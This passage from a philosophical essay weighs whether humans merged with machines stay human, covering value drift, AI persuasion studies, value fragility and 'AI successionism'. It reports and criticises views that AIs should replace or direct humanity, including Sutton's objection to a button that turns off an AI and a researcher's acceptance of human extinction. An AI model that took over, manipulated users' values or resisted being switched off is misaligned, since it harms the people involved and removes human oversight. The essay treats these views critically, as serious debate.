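| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | −20 |
| 30 | 30 | 90 | −60 |

Each version accepts the next upgrade because, looking one step ahead and judging by its own values, it sees a gain of 0.9. The original person would have done best to stop after five upgrades and would regard the thirtieth version as a disaster. This result depends on the loss growing faster than the shift. If the loss were proportional to the shift, anyone who approved of one upgrade would approve of thirty.

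A more farsighted agent would notice that each of its successors would also accept the next upgrade. Unless it could prevent that, it would have to treat the first upgrade as a commitment to all thirty, and it would refuse. People seldom reason like this about a purchase, and a company selling upgrades would have no reason to encourage them to.

A person could instead check every proposed upgrade against their original values, which would end the series of upgrades in time. But that rule would also block changes for the better. If a slave-owning family had held each generation to its founder's opinions, it would still approve of slavery. Merged people would need to let their values drift somewhat, but they would have to judge which changes were good using values that were themselves drifting.

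### Values that come from a machine's training

Some of a merged mind's values might come from the machine rather than the person. A language model picks up tendencies from the text it learns to predict. Its developers then train it further by rewarding answers that they prefer, or that another model selects by applying their written principles. The developers decide how far it should defer to its users, when it should object, and what counts as harm. A person who merged with such a system would take in these decisions along with its memory and speed.

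AI assistants already influence people without surgery. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had more than 2,500 people write about subjects such as the death penalty. Some had an assistant that suggested how to finish their sentences and favored one side. Afterwards, they reported attitudes closer to the side it favored. Most didn't notice the bias, and warning them about it didn't reduce the effect.

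Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 AI models. Further training for persuasion made models as much as 51% more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual made much less difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. More than a third of the change in people's views remained a month later.

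These experiments concern opinions on public questions, and someone can change their mind about the death penalty without changing what they care about most. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for something closer to a change in values in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. In about one in 2,100, they found a severe potential for the conversation to distort the user's value judgments, for example because the user let Claude decide whether somebody had behaved badly. They measured the potential for distortion, not its effects on people's lives. Such conversations are rare, but a system that talks to millions of people a day will have many of them.

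Parents, teachers and newspapers also shape people's values, usually without their permission, and we don't say that a child's kindness belongs to her mother. Merging with machines would differ because a company could change the values of all its customers with one update, which no parent can do, and because people would have fewer chances to object. Someone using the writing assistant could read each suggestion before accepting it, but an artificial region of the brain would supply finished thoughts that felt like the person's own.

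### Whether losing one value could spoil the rest

In "Value is Fragile" (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that a future that preserved most human values might still be worth almost nothing. He imagines a mind with nearly all our values but no boredom, which finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feeling of having made a discovery but doesn't care whether it has discovered anything. A third cares about real discoveries but not about conscious experience, so it makes them with nobody there to enjoy them.

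Yudkowsky thinks an intelligent being need not get bored. He expects that a being with different goals would explore only until further searching stopped being worthwhile, and then stick with the best thing it had found. He considers the human desire for novelty for its own sake an accident of our evolution. He also denies that a civilization that let go of human values would drift into something strange and wonderful, because the standard that would make such a change an improvement exists only in human brains.

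Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* gives a short list of the human qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's value, though he calls the exercise a fool's errand. The top three are sympathy, boredom and consciousness. Yudkowsky writes that if aliens had evolved just these three, we might even want to be friends with them. The list overlaps with the two principles Kurzweil wanted to keep, but the drive to self-improve is not among the top three.

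Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, replied in *But Exactly How Complex and Fragile?* (2019) that Yudkowsky's examples resemble the mistakes people make when they try to write their values down. Someone describing a face in words might forget to mention nostrils. A system that has learned from many faces also makes errors, but it usually still draws something that looks like a face. This reply particularly helps Kurzweil, because a merged person would start with a whole human mind rather than a list of values, so nobody would have to remember to include boredom. Bostrom also thinks a digital mind copied from a person might inherit that person's motives. But he warns that uploading or later enhancement could easily corrupt them, and an engineer could deliberately remove boredom, because it is unpleasant and many customers would pay to lose it.

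Other critics expect competition to preserve boredom. Parrots, dogs and humans get bored, while spiders and sea urchins apparently don't, and the animals that do tend to live longer and have to learn more. If merged beings had to keep adapting to a world that other clever beings kept changing, those that stopped exploring would fall behind. This is a plausible reason to expect useful curiosity to survive, but it doesn't apply to sympathy, or to curiosity about subjects with no practical use, such as the history of Byzantine hymns.

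The size of the loss also depends on how hard a civilization pursues its goals. Two neighbors with slightly different tastes can enjoy each other's gardens, but if one of them replanted a whole continent to suit a single taste, the other's favorite plants might vanish. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when a single powerful system pursues one set of goals to the limit. It is weaker when many lineages each pursue their own, because a value that one loses may survive in the others. Kurzweil expects intelligence to saturate the universe, which is about as far as anyone could pursue a goal, but he also expects plenty of variety. That variety would offer less protection if most people bought the machine part of their minds from the same few companies and so lost the same values.

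### What enhancement could cut people off from

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement, which raises abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans. He argues in *Humanity's End* (2010) that an experience can be valuable for members of one species but not another, and that radically enhanced people would lose experiences that matter to humans. He adds in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) that we value many achievements because we can imagine ourselves achieving them. An amateur runner knows something of what a marathon champion goes through, but would feel no such connection to a being that ran the distance in four minutes.

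Close relationships would be at risk too. Suppose a scientist thought a thousand times faster than people do today. If her unenhanced husband talked about his day for one minute, it would seem to her to take almost 17 hours. She could slow herself down for him, but she would have to make an effort to do what people now do naturally.

When Gates says in their conversation that everything of value is fleeting, Kurzweil gives the usual reply, that "it gets replaced by something of even greater value". David Pearce, another transhumanist philosopher, predicts in *The Biointelligence Explosion* that posthumans will explore an immense range of conscious states that natural selection put out of our reach. Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* is written as a message from one of the reader's possible future selves, who describes how good its life is and hopes the reader will choose to become it.

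Agar answers such letters with a comparison to *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace people with duplicates who are content with the change. The duplicates' contentment gives nobody else a reason to accept being replaced. Similarly, a future self's praise for its own life gives us no reason to become that self if it judges that life by standards it acquired along the way.

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom calls for developing new values beyond present human ones, but he also tries to connect them to who we are now. He draws on the philosopher David Lewis, who held that something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you were fully acquainted with it and thinking clearly. A kind of music that no human brain can follow might already be among your values in this sense. The idea is attractive, but applying it requires a judge who can get to know the music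 without becoming someone who would approve of anything. Reversible trials would help. If a person could have a new sense for a month, return to normal, and remember enough to compare, we would have good reason to take their opinion seriously. But an ordinary brain would remember less of a more radical enhancement.

Replacing something with something better can still involve a loss. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen pointed out that people value particular things, and not only the amount of value in them. A father wouldn't swap his son for a more talented boy, and he wouldn't think the swap harmless if somebody else arranged it. In his answer to Gates, Kurzweil treats valuable things as if they could be replaced by better ones without loss.

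This doesn't show that the loss would be too great to accept. Adults can no longer spend a happy afternoon in a cardboard box, and few of them wish they had stayed five years old. Every parent knows from experience what growing up leads to, though, while no one can yet tell us what being posthuman is like. Agar's argument is therefore a good reason to go slowly and keep changes reversible, but not to rule them out.

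### Whether competition would leave only growth

So far, somebody has always chosen the change, even if they chose badly. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom considers how values could disappear even if everyone who held them kept them. If beings with other values multiplied faster, the original values would become increasingly rare.

Bostrom describes two ways this could happen. In one, uploaded minds find it efficient to replace parts of themselves with standard modules, as companies contract out their accounting. They begin with arithmetic and go on to memory and planning, until nothing in the system is conscious and nobody is left to benefit from its immensely productive economy. In the other, minds stay conscious but give up everything that isn't economically useful, including humor, games, art and friendship. Bostrom accepts that some of these activities may have helped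 our ancestors to reproduce, perhaps by showing off their talents as a peacock's tail shows off its health. But minds that could inspect each other directly wouldn't need to demonstrate their intelligence by writing poems.

A simple model shows how fast this could work. Two groups start with equal wealth. One puts everything into growth and grows by 10% each period. The other spends part of its income on art and play and grows by 8%. After *n* periods, the second group's share of the total is

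1.08ⁿ / (1.08ⁿ + 1.10ⁿ).

| Periods | Share of the group that spends on art and play |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 50 | 29% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 200 | 2.5% |
| 500 | 0.01% |

Nobody attacks the second group or persuades it to change. After 100 periods it has about 2,200 times its starting wealth, and presumably more art than ever. Having a small share of the world's wealth hurts it only if the larger group can outvote it, outbid it for something scarce, or take what it has. With secure property and plenty of room, a civilization with a very small share could still live very well.

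Growth also can't continue forever. Over 500 periods the faster group would have to grow to about 500 billion billion times its original size, and it would probably run out of matter or energy first. If growth stopped for both groups after 50 periods and each kept what it had, the second group would hold 29% permanently. If nobody could enforce the second group's ownership, the end of growth would be the most dangerous time, because the faster group could then expand only by taking from others.

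In the model, art contributes nothing to growth. If music attracted talented recruits, or idle play led to inventions, the benefits could make up the missing two points. Some of what we enjoy probably does add at least as much growth as it takes away. But competition would then preserve only the kinds and amounts of play that do so.

Coordination could also keep the groups level. If they started with equal wealth, a levy of about 0.9% of the faster group's holdings each period, paid to the other group, would be enough. That is surprisingly little, but someone would have to collect it from beings who cared only about growth and could move away. Bostrom thinks reliable control over this kind of evolution would require a "singleton", his term for a single authority with no rivals, such as a world government or a superintelligent machine. But Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when a singleton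 has slightly wrong values.

The assumption most favorable to the pessimists is that nobody ever changes sides. In real life people do, as when merchants' grandchildren collect paintings. If just 1% of the faster group's wealth passed to people who took up art each period, the faster group would still grow by 8.9% per period, but the other group's share would settle at about 55% of the total. Human societies have probably benefited a good deal from this kind of transfer.

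Beings that could choose their own aims might close it. By Bostrom's own argument, a lineage that cared only about growth would have an instrumental reason to ensure its successors cared about nothing else, and machines might copy their aims far more exactly than merchants can. The same protection of values that would help a mother keep her love for her daughter through fifty upgrades would also help that lineage keep out anything resembling such love.

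Kurzweil's belief that evolution leads to more love and beauty looks doubtful, because evolution produced parasites such as tapeworms as well as parental love in animals whose young needed care. The traits that flourish among merged beings will be those that give an advantage under their conditions, unless these beings agree to limit the competition.

On the strong reading, Kurzweil's claim describes the faster group perfectly, because its members push past every limit they meet. But they have given up everything he told Gates he wanted to keep.

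## Belonging to humanity, and being its heir

A lineage that cared only about growth would raise three questions that people tend to confuse: whether its members are human, whether it would be wrong to mistreat them, and whether we should be glad if they took over from us. The answers can differ. A murderer is human and has rights, but nobody would name him as guardian of their children. It is wrong to kick a dog, even though it isn't human. Kurzweil's definition answers only the first question, though readers who find it comforting are probably hoping to hear that they can trust whoever takes over from us.

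### Four tests and three cases

People who ask whether merged beings are human may be thinking of their species, their descent, their capacities and way of life, or their striving. Each of these tests gives different results for three cases. The first is Noland Arbaugh, who has an implant that lets him move a cursor. The second is Dave. Surgeons replaced his brain with circuits over a hundred months, and he has since replaced his body, so he has no biological parts left. The third is an AI that people built and trained, which never had biological parts.

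Biologists often define a species as a population whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. Nicholas Agar uses this definition to say that posthumans would appear once enhancement had left people unable to reproduce with the unenhanced. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, the philosopher David Roden (2013) objects that the definition doesn't cover beings that reproduce without sex, and that it would matter less if laboratories routinely moved genes between species. The definition also ignores how much enhancement has changed people's minds.

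Dave has a better claim to being human if being human depends on descent. He had human parents, so by that standard he is human if he is still the person they had. A mind that Dave designed from scratch would not be human unless building counts as a kind of descent, as Roden thinks it should. Roden defines "wide descent" to cover whatever results from a technical process that some part of human society starts, and whatever results from that in turn, so AIs and uploaded minds are both our descendants. But he doesn't say that all our descendants will be human, and he is right not to, because we descend from single-celled organisms and are not single-celled ourselves.

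A test of capacities or way of life sounds closer to what people care about. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (The New Atlantis, 2003), Charles Rubin names biological bodies, joy and suffering, and birth and death as fundamentals of human life that modern inventions have not changed. Dave has lost his biological body and may never die, but he still knows joy and suffering if the circuits preserved his feelings. But a newborn can't reason and a patient in a coma feels no joy, yet both are human. So the test has to concern what is normal for a being's kind, and we can't apply it to Dave until we know which kind he belongs to.

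| Test | Arbaugh, with an implant | Dave, fully replaced | An AI with no biological part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological species | Human | Not human | Not human |
| Descent by birth | Human | Human, if he is still the same person | Not human |
| Descent that includes building | Human | Human | Human |
| Capacities or way of life | Human | Depends on what the circuits preserved | Depends on what it can feel and do, but it has no body or childhood |
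| Striving | Human, if he strives or his civilization does | Human on the same condition | Human on the same condition |

If striving were the only test, the AI would therefore count as human. Adding a requirement of human ancestry would exclude ambitious aliens but not the AI, because Kurzweil counts machines whose design derives from ours as human. Requiring birth would exclude the AI, but it would also exclude the minds that merged people designed rather than gave birth to, and these could soon outnumber everyone ever born. Birth is also the kind of biological test that Kurzweil rejects.

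He may be happy to include the AI, but then his claim no longer depends on merger. If AIs killed everybody next year and went on improving themselves, humanity would have survived by this definition.

### Counting nanobots

Kurzweil defends his definition in 2005 mainly by mocking the alternative. He asks whether someone with a bionic heart is still human, then someone with one neurological implant, then two, then ten nanobots (robots too small to see) in the brain, then 500 million. He asks whether we should set a boundary at 650 million, with people below it human and people above it posthuman, but that number would be as hard to defend as any other.

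This is the puzzle about baldness again, which philosophers call a sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. In full, Kurzweil's version goes like this:

1. A person with no nanobots is human.
2. If a person with some number of nanobots is human, one more nanobot won't change that.
3. So a person with any number of nanobots is human.

But the same reasoning also works in reverse. If a machine made entirely of nanobots isn't human, replacing one nanobot with a living cell surely can't make it human, and neither can the next replacement. After enough replacements, the machine has become an ordinary living person, who by this reasoning isn't human either. Because the argument can be used to prove both that everything in the series is human and that nothing is, it can't establish whether either end is human.

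Step 2 goes wrong because a difference too small to notice can still be real. If each nanobot made someone a billionth less human, ten would have no detectable effect, but 500 million would leave that person half human. Being human is surely not so easy to measure, but evolution shows that small changes can add up in this way. Every one of our ancestors was the same kind of creature as its parents, yet the earliest were single cells.

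Kurzweil could reply that every stage in his series is human, since a machine that strives to improve itself is human too. But this reply assumes the definition he is defending, so the nanobot example adds no support for it.

The number of nanobots is also a poor guide to how much a person has changed. A woman would change less if five hundred million nanobots cleaned her arteries than if ten determined whom she loved. Kurzweil's critics can therefore say which changes matter without naming a number, and accept that some cases will be borderline.

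The argument does show that it would be foolish to make anyone's basic rights depend on a count of nanobots, because somebody would lose those rights over a single nanobot. Laws sometimes need an arbitrary line, though. Some countries set the voting age at 18 even though nobody becomes wiser overnight, and no one concludes from this that toddlers should vote.

### Becoming independent of human society

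Roden asks what a being depends on, rather than which property all humans share. He calls the worldwide system of people, languages, institutions and machines the "Wide Human". Anything that can't keep functioning without the system and contributes something to it belongs to it. Mobile phones, domesticated animals and toothbrushes are therefore "wide humans". People are human in both this sense and the narrow, biological one.

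He draws the boundary so widely because people and their inventions have long shaped each other. Dairy farming gave an advantage to people who could digest milk as adults, so the first herders unknowingly changed their descendants' bodies. Nobody is born able to do arithmetic with very large numbers, but we can do it because our culture has stored numerals and methods such as long division.

In Roden's view, a being becomes posthuman when technical changes allow it to leave this system and function on its own. Its later descendants are posthuman too. He calls this the disconnection thesis and develops it in his book *Posthuman Life* (2014). The thesis leaves open what posthumans would be like. Arbaugh is human by this standard, and Dave is a wide human for as long as his circuits need human power stations and repairs. Today's AIs are wide humans too, because people build, maintain and power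 them. An AI that could maintain and copy itself without us would be posthuman, even if it still did familiar human things such as writing poetry.

This resembles Kurzweil's later formulation, in which being human means being part of a civilization. But on Roden's account, the drive to exceed limits could end a being's membership in humanity. Depending on human society is a limitation, so a lineage determined to overcome every limitation would have a reason to end that dependence. If merged beings settled around another star and no longer needed anything from Earth, they would have become posthuman by exceeding their limits, which is what Kurzweil thinks makes them human.

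Roden's account gives no guidance about whom to welcome, and he doesn't intend it to. Under it, a self-sufficient colony of uploaded people who still sang to their children would be posthuman, while a merciless AI that ran a factory with human staff would be a wide human.

Roden's practical conclusion is harder to accept. He thinks we can't predict what posthumans will be like from the technology that produces them, so we can judge them only once they exist. He argues that we ought to judge them because we may be responsible for their existence, and that this gives us an interest in making or becoming them. He considers the objection that we shouldn't take such a risk, and replies that a rule against every technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid nearly everything, including the decision to give a technology up. That is true, but a milder rule would forbid only experiments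 that nobody could stop, and making beings that don't need us looks like one of those. The review of *Posthuman Life* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* adds, as another reason for caution, that posthumans might be able to act and plan without being moral agents, since morality also involves motivation and emotion.

### Restraint, mortality and a nature nobody chose

The environmental writer Bill McKibben thinks Kurzweil and his allies have chosen the wrong trait, and he made the case in his book *Enough* (2003). In *Design-a-kid* (2003), he writes, "What makes us special is that we can restrain ourselves." He contrasts people with the beavers behind his house. If someone pulls a few logs out of their dam, they hear the water trickling and come out within minutes to repair it. People build far larger dams, but they sometimes decide against them. Campaigners kept dams out of the Grand Canyon,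 and in 1999 the US interior secretary set off the explosives that destroyed a working hydroelectric dam in Maine so that fish could pass.

McKibben calls the drive to exceed limits integral to us and says that even saints feel it. But he argues that it is only half of human nature, so a merged being that could do nothing but strive would be more like a beaver than a person.

Restraint, however, has some of the same problems as striving. Other animals can pass up a small treat to get a bigger one later, and a machine could also decline to do things. Enhancement might even increase restraint, since poor impulse control is one of the faults Max More wants technology to correct. McKibben could answer that restraint counts only when somebody freely chooses it. He worries about a child whose parents have engineered her to be devout, because her faith would be obedience to the proteins in her brain.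 He says children can rebel against their upbringing but would find it hard to rebel against their own cells.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas makes a similar argument without the religion in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001). He thinks people can see themselves as authors of their own lives, and as one another's equals, partly because no other person designed them. An adult who buys an implant does not raise this problem, since she is changing only herself. But the minds that merged people designed would be in the same position as a genetically engineered child. The usual reply is that nobody chooses their own genes, and leaving them to chance is not obviously more respectful than letting a loving parent choose. This reply works well for a gift such as a good memory, which the child can use for any purpose, but less well if designers choose what the child will care about, as a lineage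 that guarded its values would.

Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, emphasizes mortality. His essay *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (First Things, 2001) asks why we shouldn't want to live forever. The Claremont Review of Books lists the benefits he finds in a finite life: interest and engagement, seriousness and aspiration, beauty and love, and virtue and moral excellence. Someone who can't die, for example, can't lay down her life for a friend. The Stream's *How Terribly Strange to Be Seventy* describes one of Kass's models, Odysseus, who refuses immortality and chooses to suffer and endure for his home and family.

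The ethicist Daniel Callahan, quoted in Bioethics Today's *Living Forever as Leon Kass*, was unconvinced. At 75, he had not found that approaching death made him think more seriously about his life, and he denied that our humanity could depend on how long we live. Merged beings might not be safe from death anyway. Rubin notes that Kurzweil expects about half the machine world's computing power to go to security against threats such as viruses and hostile nanotechnology. Such a world would offer plenty of occasions for courage. Kass's argument is more convincing about a being with perfect backups, who could never lose anything that mattered.

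Kass has also argued that repugnance can express a wisdom that reason can't put into words. Adam Kirsch, in The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*, replies that many people once felt the same revulsion at homosexuality and interracial marriage. But Kirsch finds a better argument behind Kass's repugnance, that a good life would be worth less if technology gave it to us without effort. On this reading, Kass values striving as much as Kurzweil does, but he fears that its success will leave us nothing to strive for, while Kurzweil is sure there will always be greater challenges.

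Francis Fukuyama raises a political concern in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). He thinks equal rights rest on a nature that all humans share. If some people engineered themselves into something superior, he asks, what rights would they claim over the people they had left behind?

### Dignity without being human

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) offers a transhumanist reply to both Kass and Fukuyama. Bostrom separates the fear that being posthuman would itself be degrading from the fear that posthumans would endanger ordinary people. In response to the first, he argues for a concept of dignity wide enough to include many possible posthumans. He also accuses his opponents of a double standard. A hunter-gatherer might already consider our lives posthuman because of our cities, books and medicines, but we don't think these have taken away our dignity, so he sees no reason to assume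 that further changes would.

Bostrom answers the fear that posthumans would be dangerous by pointing out that people of very unequal abilities already live together under laws that protect the weak. He is right, but those laws work partly because even the strongest person needs other people and can't defeat all of them together. Posthumans who had become independent in Roden's sense might not need anyone, and a few of them might be stronger than everyone else combined. Bostrom's reply to Fukuyama is therefore weaker than his reply to Kass.

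If Bostrom is right about dignity, whether a merged being is human matters less than Kurzweil and his critics assume. Bostrom, whom Kurzweil quotes at the start of chapter 7, says that "substrate is morally irrelevant", provided that it doesn't affect how a being functions or whether it is conscious. On this view, it would be wrong to torture Dave whatever we called him, and just as wrong to torture an AI that could suffer. A being probably has to be conscious to have this kind of moral standing, but it doesn't have to remember us, share our values, love anybody or be ambitious. A contented man has as much right not to be hurt as an ambitious one, and a company can strive to grow without being conscious.

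Moral standing doesn't make a being our heir, though. A stranger has a right not to be robbed, but that doesn't entitle him to inherit anyone's house.

### Whether AIs are literally our descendants

In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, the economist Robin Hanson offers a reason to treat AIs as heirs. He says evolved creatures are reliably wary of rivals who exist at the same time, even similar ones, but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He argues that future AIs are literally our descendants. In the general theory of natural selection, he says, a descendant is any later thing that an earlier thing causes to resemble it, with a similar tendency to produce more of the same. People pass on behavior through culture as well as DNA, and AIs are inheriting as much of our culture as they can.

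Hanson accepts the odd consequence that if someone kicks a pebble and it knocks other pebbles the same way, those pebbles are technically descendants. So are a novel and the books it inspires. He thinks most such descendants aren't worth much, and that those most worth indulging inherit more of our features, need our support more, do less harm to our other descendants and seem more likely to spread widely. He thinks advanced AIs will do well by these standards.

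One reader objects that biologists don't use the word "descendant" this way. A more damaging objection is that even if the word fits, Hanson hasn't explained why we should care about such descendants, especially if they replaced our children. His pebble example supports this objection, because if a pebble can be a descendant, being one carries no moral weight. The case for AIs then has to rest on what they inherit and how they behave. The habit he describes is also a product of evolution, which gave us other habits that we try to break. Finally, AIs already share the world with us, so they can be both our rivals and our descendants, as grown children sometimes are.

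AIs could inherit our drive to self-improve, but it would be a strange trait to choose first, since parents who hope to see something of themselves in a child are seldom thinking of their own ambition.

### The case for handing over

Some people want AIs to replace us. Sigal Samuel describes them in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), after attending an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 about building a "worthy successor". Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there. The organizer, AI market researcher Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and have kinds of experience and moral value that we can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? A researcher from one of the big AI companies told Samuel that he could accept human extinction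 because the human spirit would live on in AIs, which learn from human writing.

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, has said that succession to AI is inevitable and that we should not resist it, according to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him comparing AIs to children and asking whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. But we don't generally let children do whatever they like, and if a grown son planned to kill the family, his parents would be right to stop him.

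Faggella's torch is a better argument because it appeals to something nearly everyone values. But it depends on AIs being conscious, and nobody knows how to establish that. If they aren't, handing them the torch would put out the flame. Even if they are, one torch can light another without going out, so the argument gives us a reason to create conscious AIs but not to let people die.

Samuel replies that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". This explains why people are entitled to defend themselves without first proving that they are the best things in the universe. But his argument wouldn't persuade a successor, who would be valuable to itself, so comparing totals of value can't settle the dispute unless both sides agree on whose valuing counts.

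The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander thinks that whether the future should be human depends on who or what would succeed us. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he describes two futures. In one, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember humanity fondly, make art we might not understand, and argue about philosophy. In the other, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paper clips. Both successors would have more drive than we do, and the paper-clip maker might have the most.

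Alexander judges a possible successor to humanity by whether it is conscious, whether it consists of distinct individuals, and whether it cares about art, science and philosophy. Any ambitious machine will study physics, because physics is useful. Music may be an accident of how human brains work, so a machine built for a single purpose could easily not care about it. But even excellent successors wouldn't be entitled to take over by force. Alexander thinks we should fight back if cultured, conscious aliens came to kill us for the Earth's resources, because rights to life, liberty and property don't depend on being the most advanced species.

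Alexander also doubts that our successors will be merged with machines. People use swords, cars and laptops without joining them to their bodies, though surgeons could have implanted a sword in an arm. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, a grandmaster working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects any period in which merged minds would be the most capable to end before anyone can merge properly. If he is right, Kurzweil can't assume that whoever inherits the future will be us.

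### Merger as another way of being replaced

Émile Torres objects that the argument about AI successors distracts from people like Kurzweil. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) distinguishes those who want new, separate AIs to displace humanity from those who want humans to be transformed into posthumans. Torres argues that both groups expect *Homo sapiens* to give way, and that our species would disappear under either of the options that Sam Altman presented as opposites in 2017. In a post that Torres quotes elsewhere, Altman wrote that people could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade into a branch of the evolutionary tree, or could find out what a successful merge looks like. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.)

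Some people who favor posthumans say that ordinary humans could live alongside them. Torres calls this totally implausible, because ordinary people would have no economic or political use and would take up resources that posthumans wanted.

That conclusion follows if posthumans keep only what is useful to them. It is less certain if they have any sympathy, which leads people to look after elderly parents and set aside land for wolves. Wolves are still not very secure, though, and merged people who kept only the drive to self-improve would have no reason to set aside anything. Torres's objection to the strong reading of Kurzweil's claim is therefore hard to answer.

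How a species ends also matters. If everyone chose to merge, survived the process and was glad of it, *Homo sapiens* would disappear without anyone dying. That differs from a massacre, even if a biologist would record both as extinction. This difference depends on people really surviving, and on nobody having to merge to keep a job or a vote.

Rubin raised an earlier version of this doubt. The roboticist Hans Moravec writes that "we" must discard our parts to keep up with competitors, until our memories and interests lie in a dusty archive. Rubin asks who this "we" is. Beings that design themselves will choose what to keep. They may have no use for love or curiosity, and writers on escaping the human condition give them few reasons to keep much of it.

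### Who decides

Even kind successors could take something important from us. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many people in San Francisco's AI industry now count it as a success if humanity survives but an AI directs its future. Critics call this view "handoverism". In an essay Teslo discusses, Alexander says that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it shared their values, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. Teslo asks what democracy would mean then, and at what point most of humanity would have agreed to this.

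In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball describes how competition could lead to a handover that nobody planned. If AI ran a company better than people did, and human managers only slowed it down, their rivals' success would push them to give up control. Some prominent researchers reject the idea of handing over control. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike disavows it and that Boaz Barak wants people to keep control with the help of AIs that monitor other AIs. Mowshowitz agrees that handing over is a bad plan, but he thinks every alternative is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

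Merger could avoid this by making people as capable as the machines, so that they could go on making the decisions. But if the machine part of each mind made nearly all of them, each merged person would have handed over power individually, and there would be no government or company to take it back from.

Teslo's objection is a problem for Kurzweil's definition too. Suppose a benevolent AI kept everybody healthy and amused while it explored the galaxy. By Kurzweil's later formulation, the people would still be human because their civilization would be extending its boundaries, even if they took no part in the exploration. But someone who values striving presumably wants to do some of it and to have a say in where it leads.

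### What an heir would need to share with us

The traits that would make a successor worth wanting are easier to judge one at a time. Consciousness is almost a requirement, because a successor without it could not experience the world it inherited.

Successors who loved one another would have lives we could recognize as good, even if they cared nothing for us. But anyone who expects to be alive when these successors take over also needs them to care about people who have not merged.

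Whether our successors remember us matters less than whether they are kind and conscious. It would be pleasant if they remembered us fondly, as in Alexander's hopeful story, but a kind great-granddaughter who can't name her great-grandparents is a better heir than a cruel one who has memorized the family tree. Storing every book ever written would not make an unconscious machine any more worth having as a successor.

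Humanity's heirs wouldn't need to share all our values. Our great-grandparents would disapprove of some of them, and were wrong about several things. But our heirs would need to care enough about other beings, and be interested enough in things for their own sake, for us to see why their lives were worth living. We might also want them to let others refuse to join them, which is a form of the restraint that McKibben admires.

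Ambition is a different sort of qualification because it makes a successor more effective at whatever it already cares about. A civilization with no ambition might never cure another disease or avoid an asteroid, so a successor with all the other traits would be better for having some. But if a successor didn't care about anybody, we would have good reason to hope it had little ambition.
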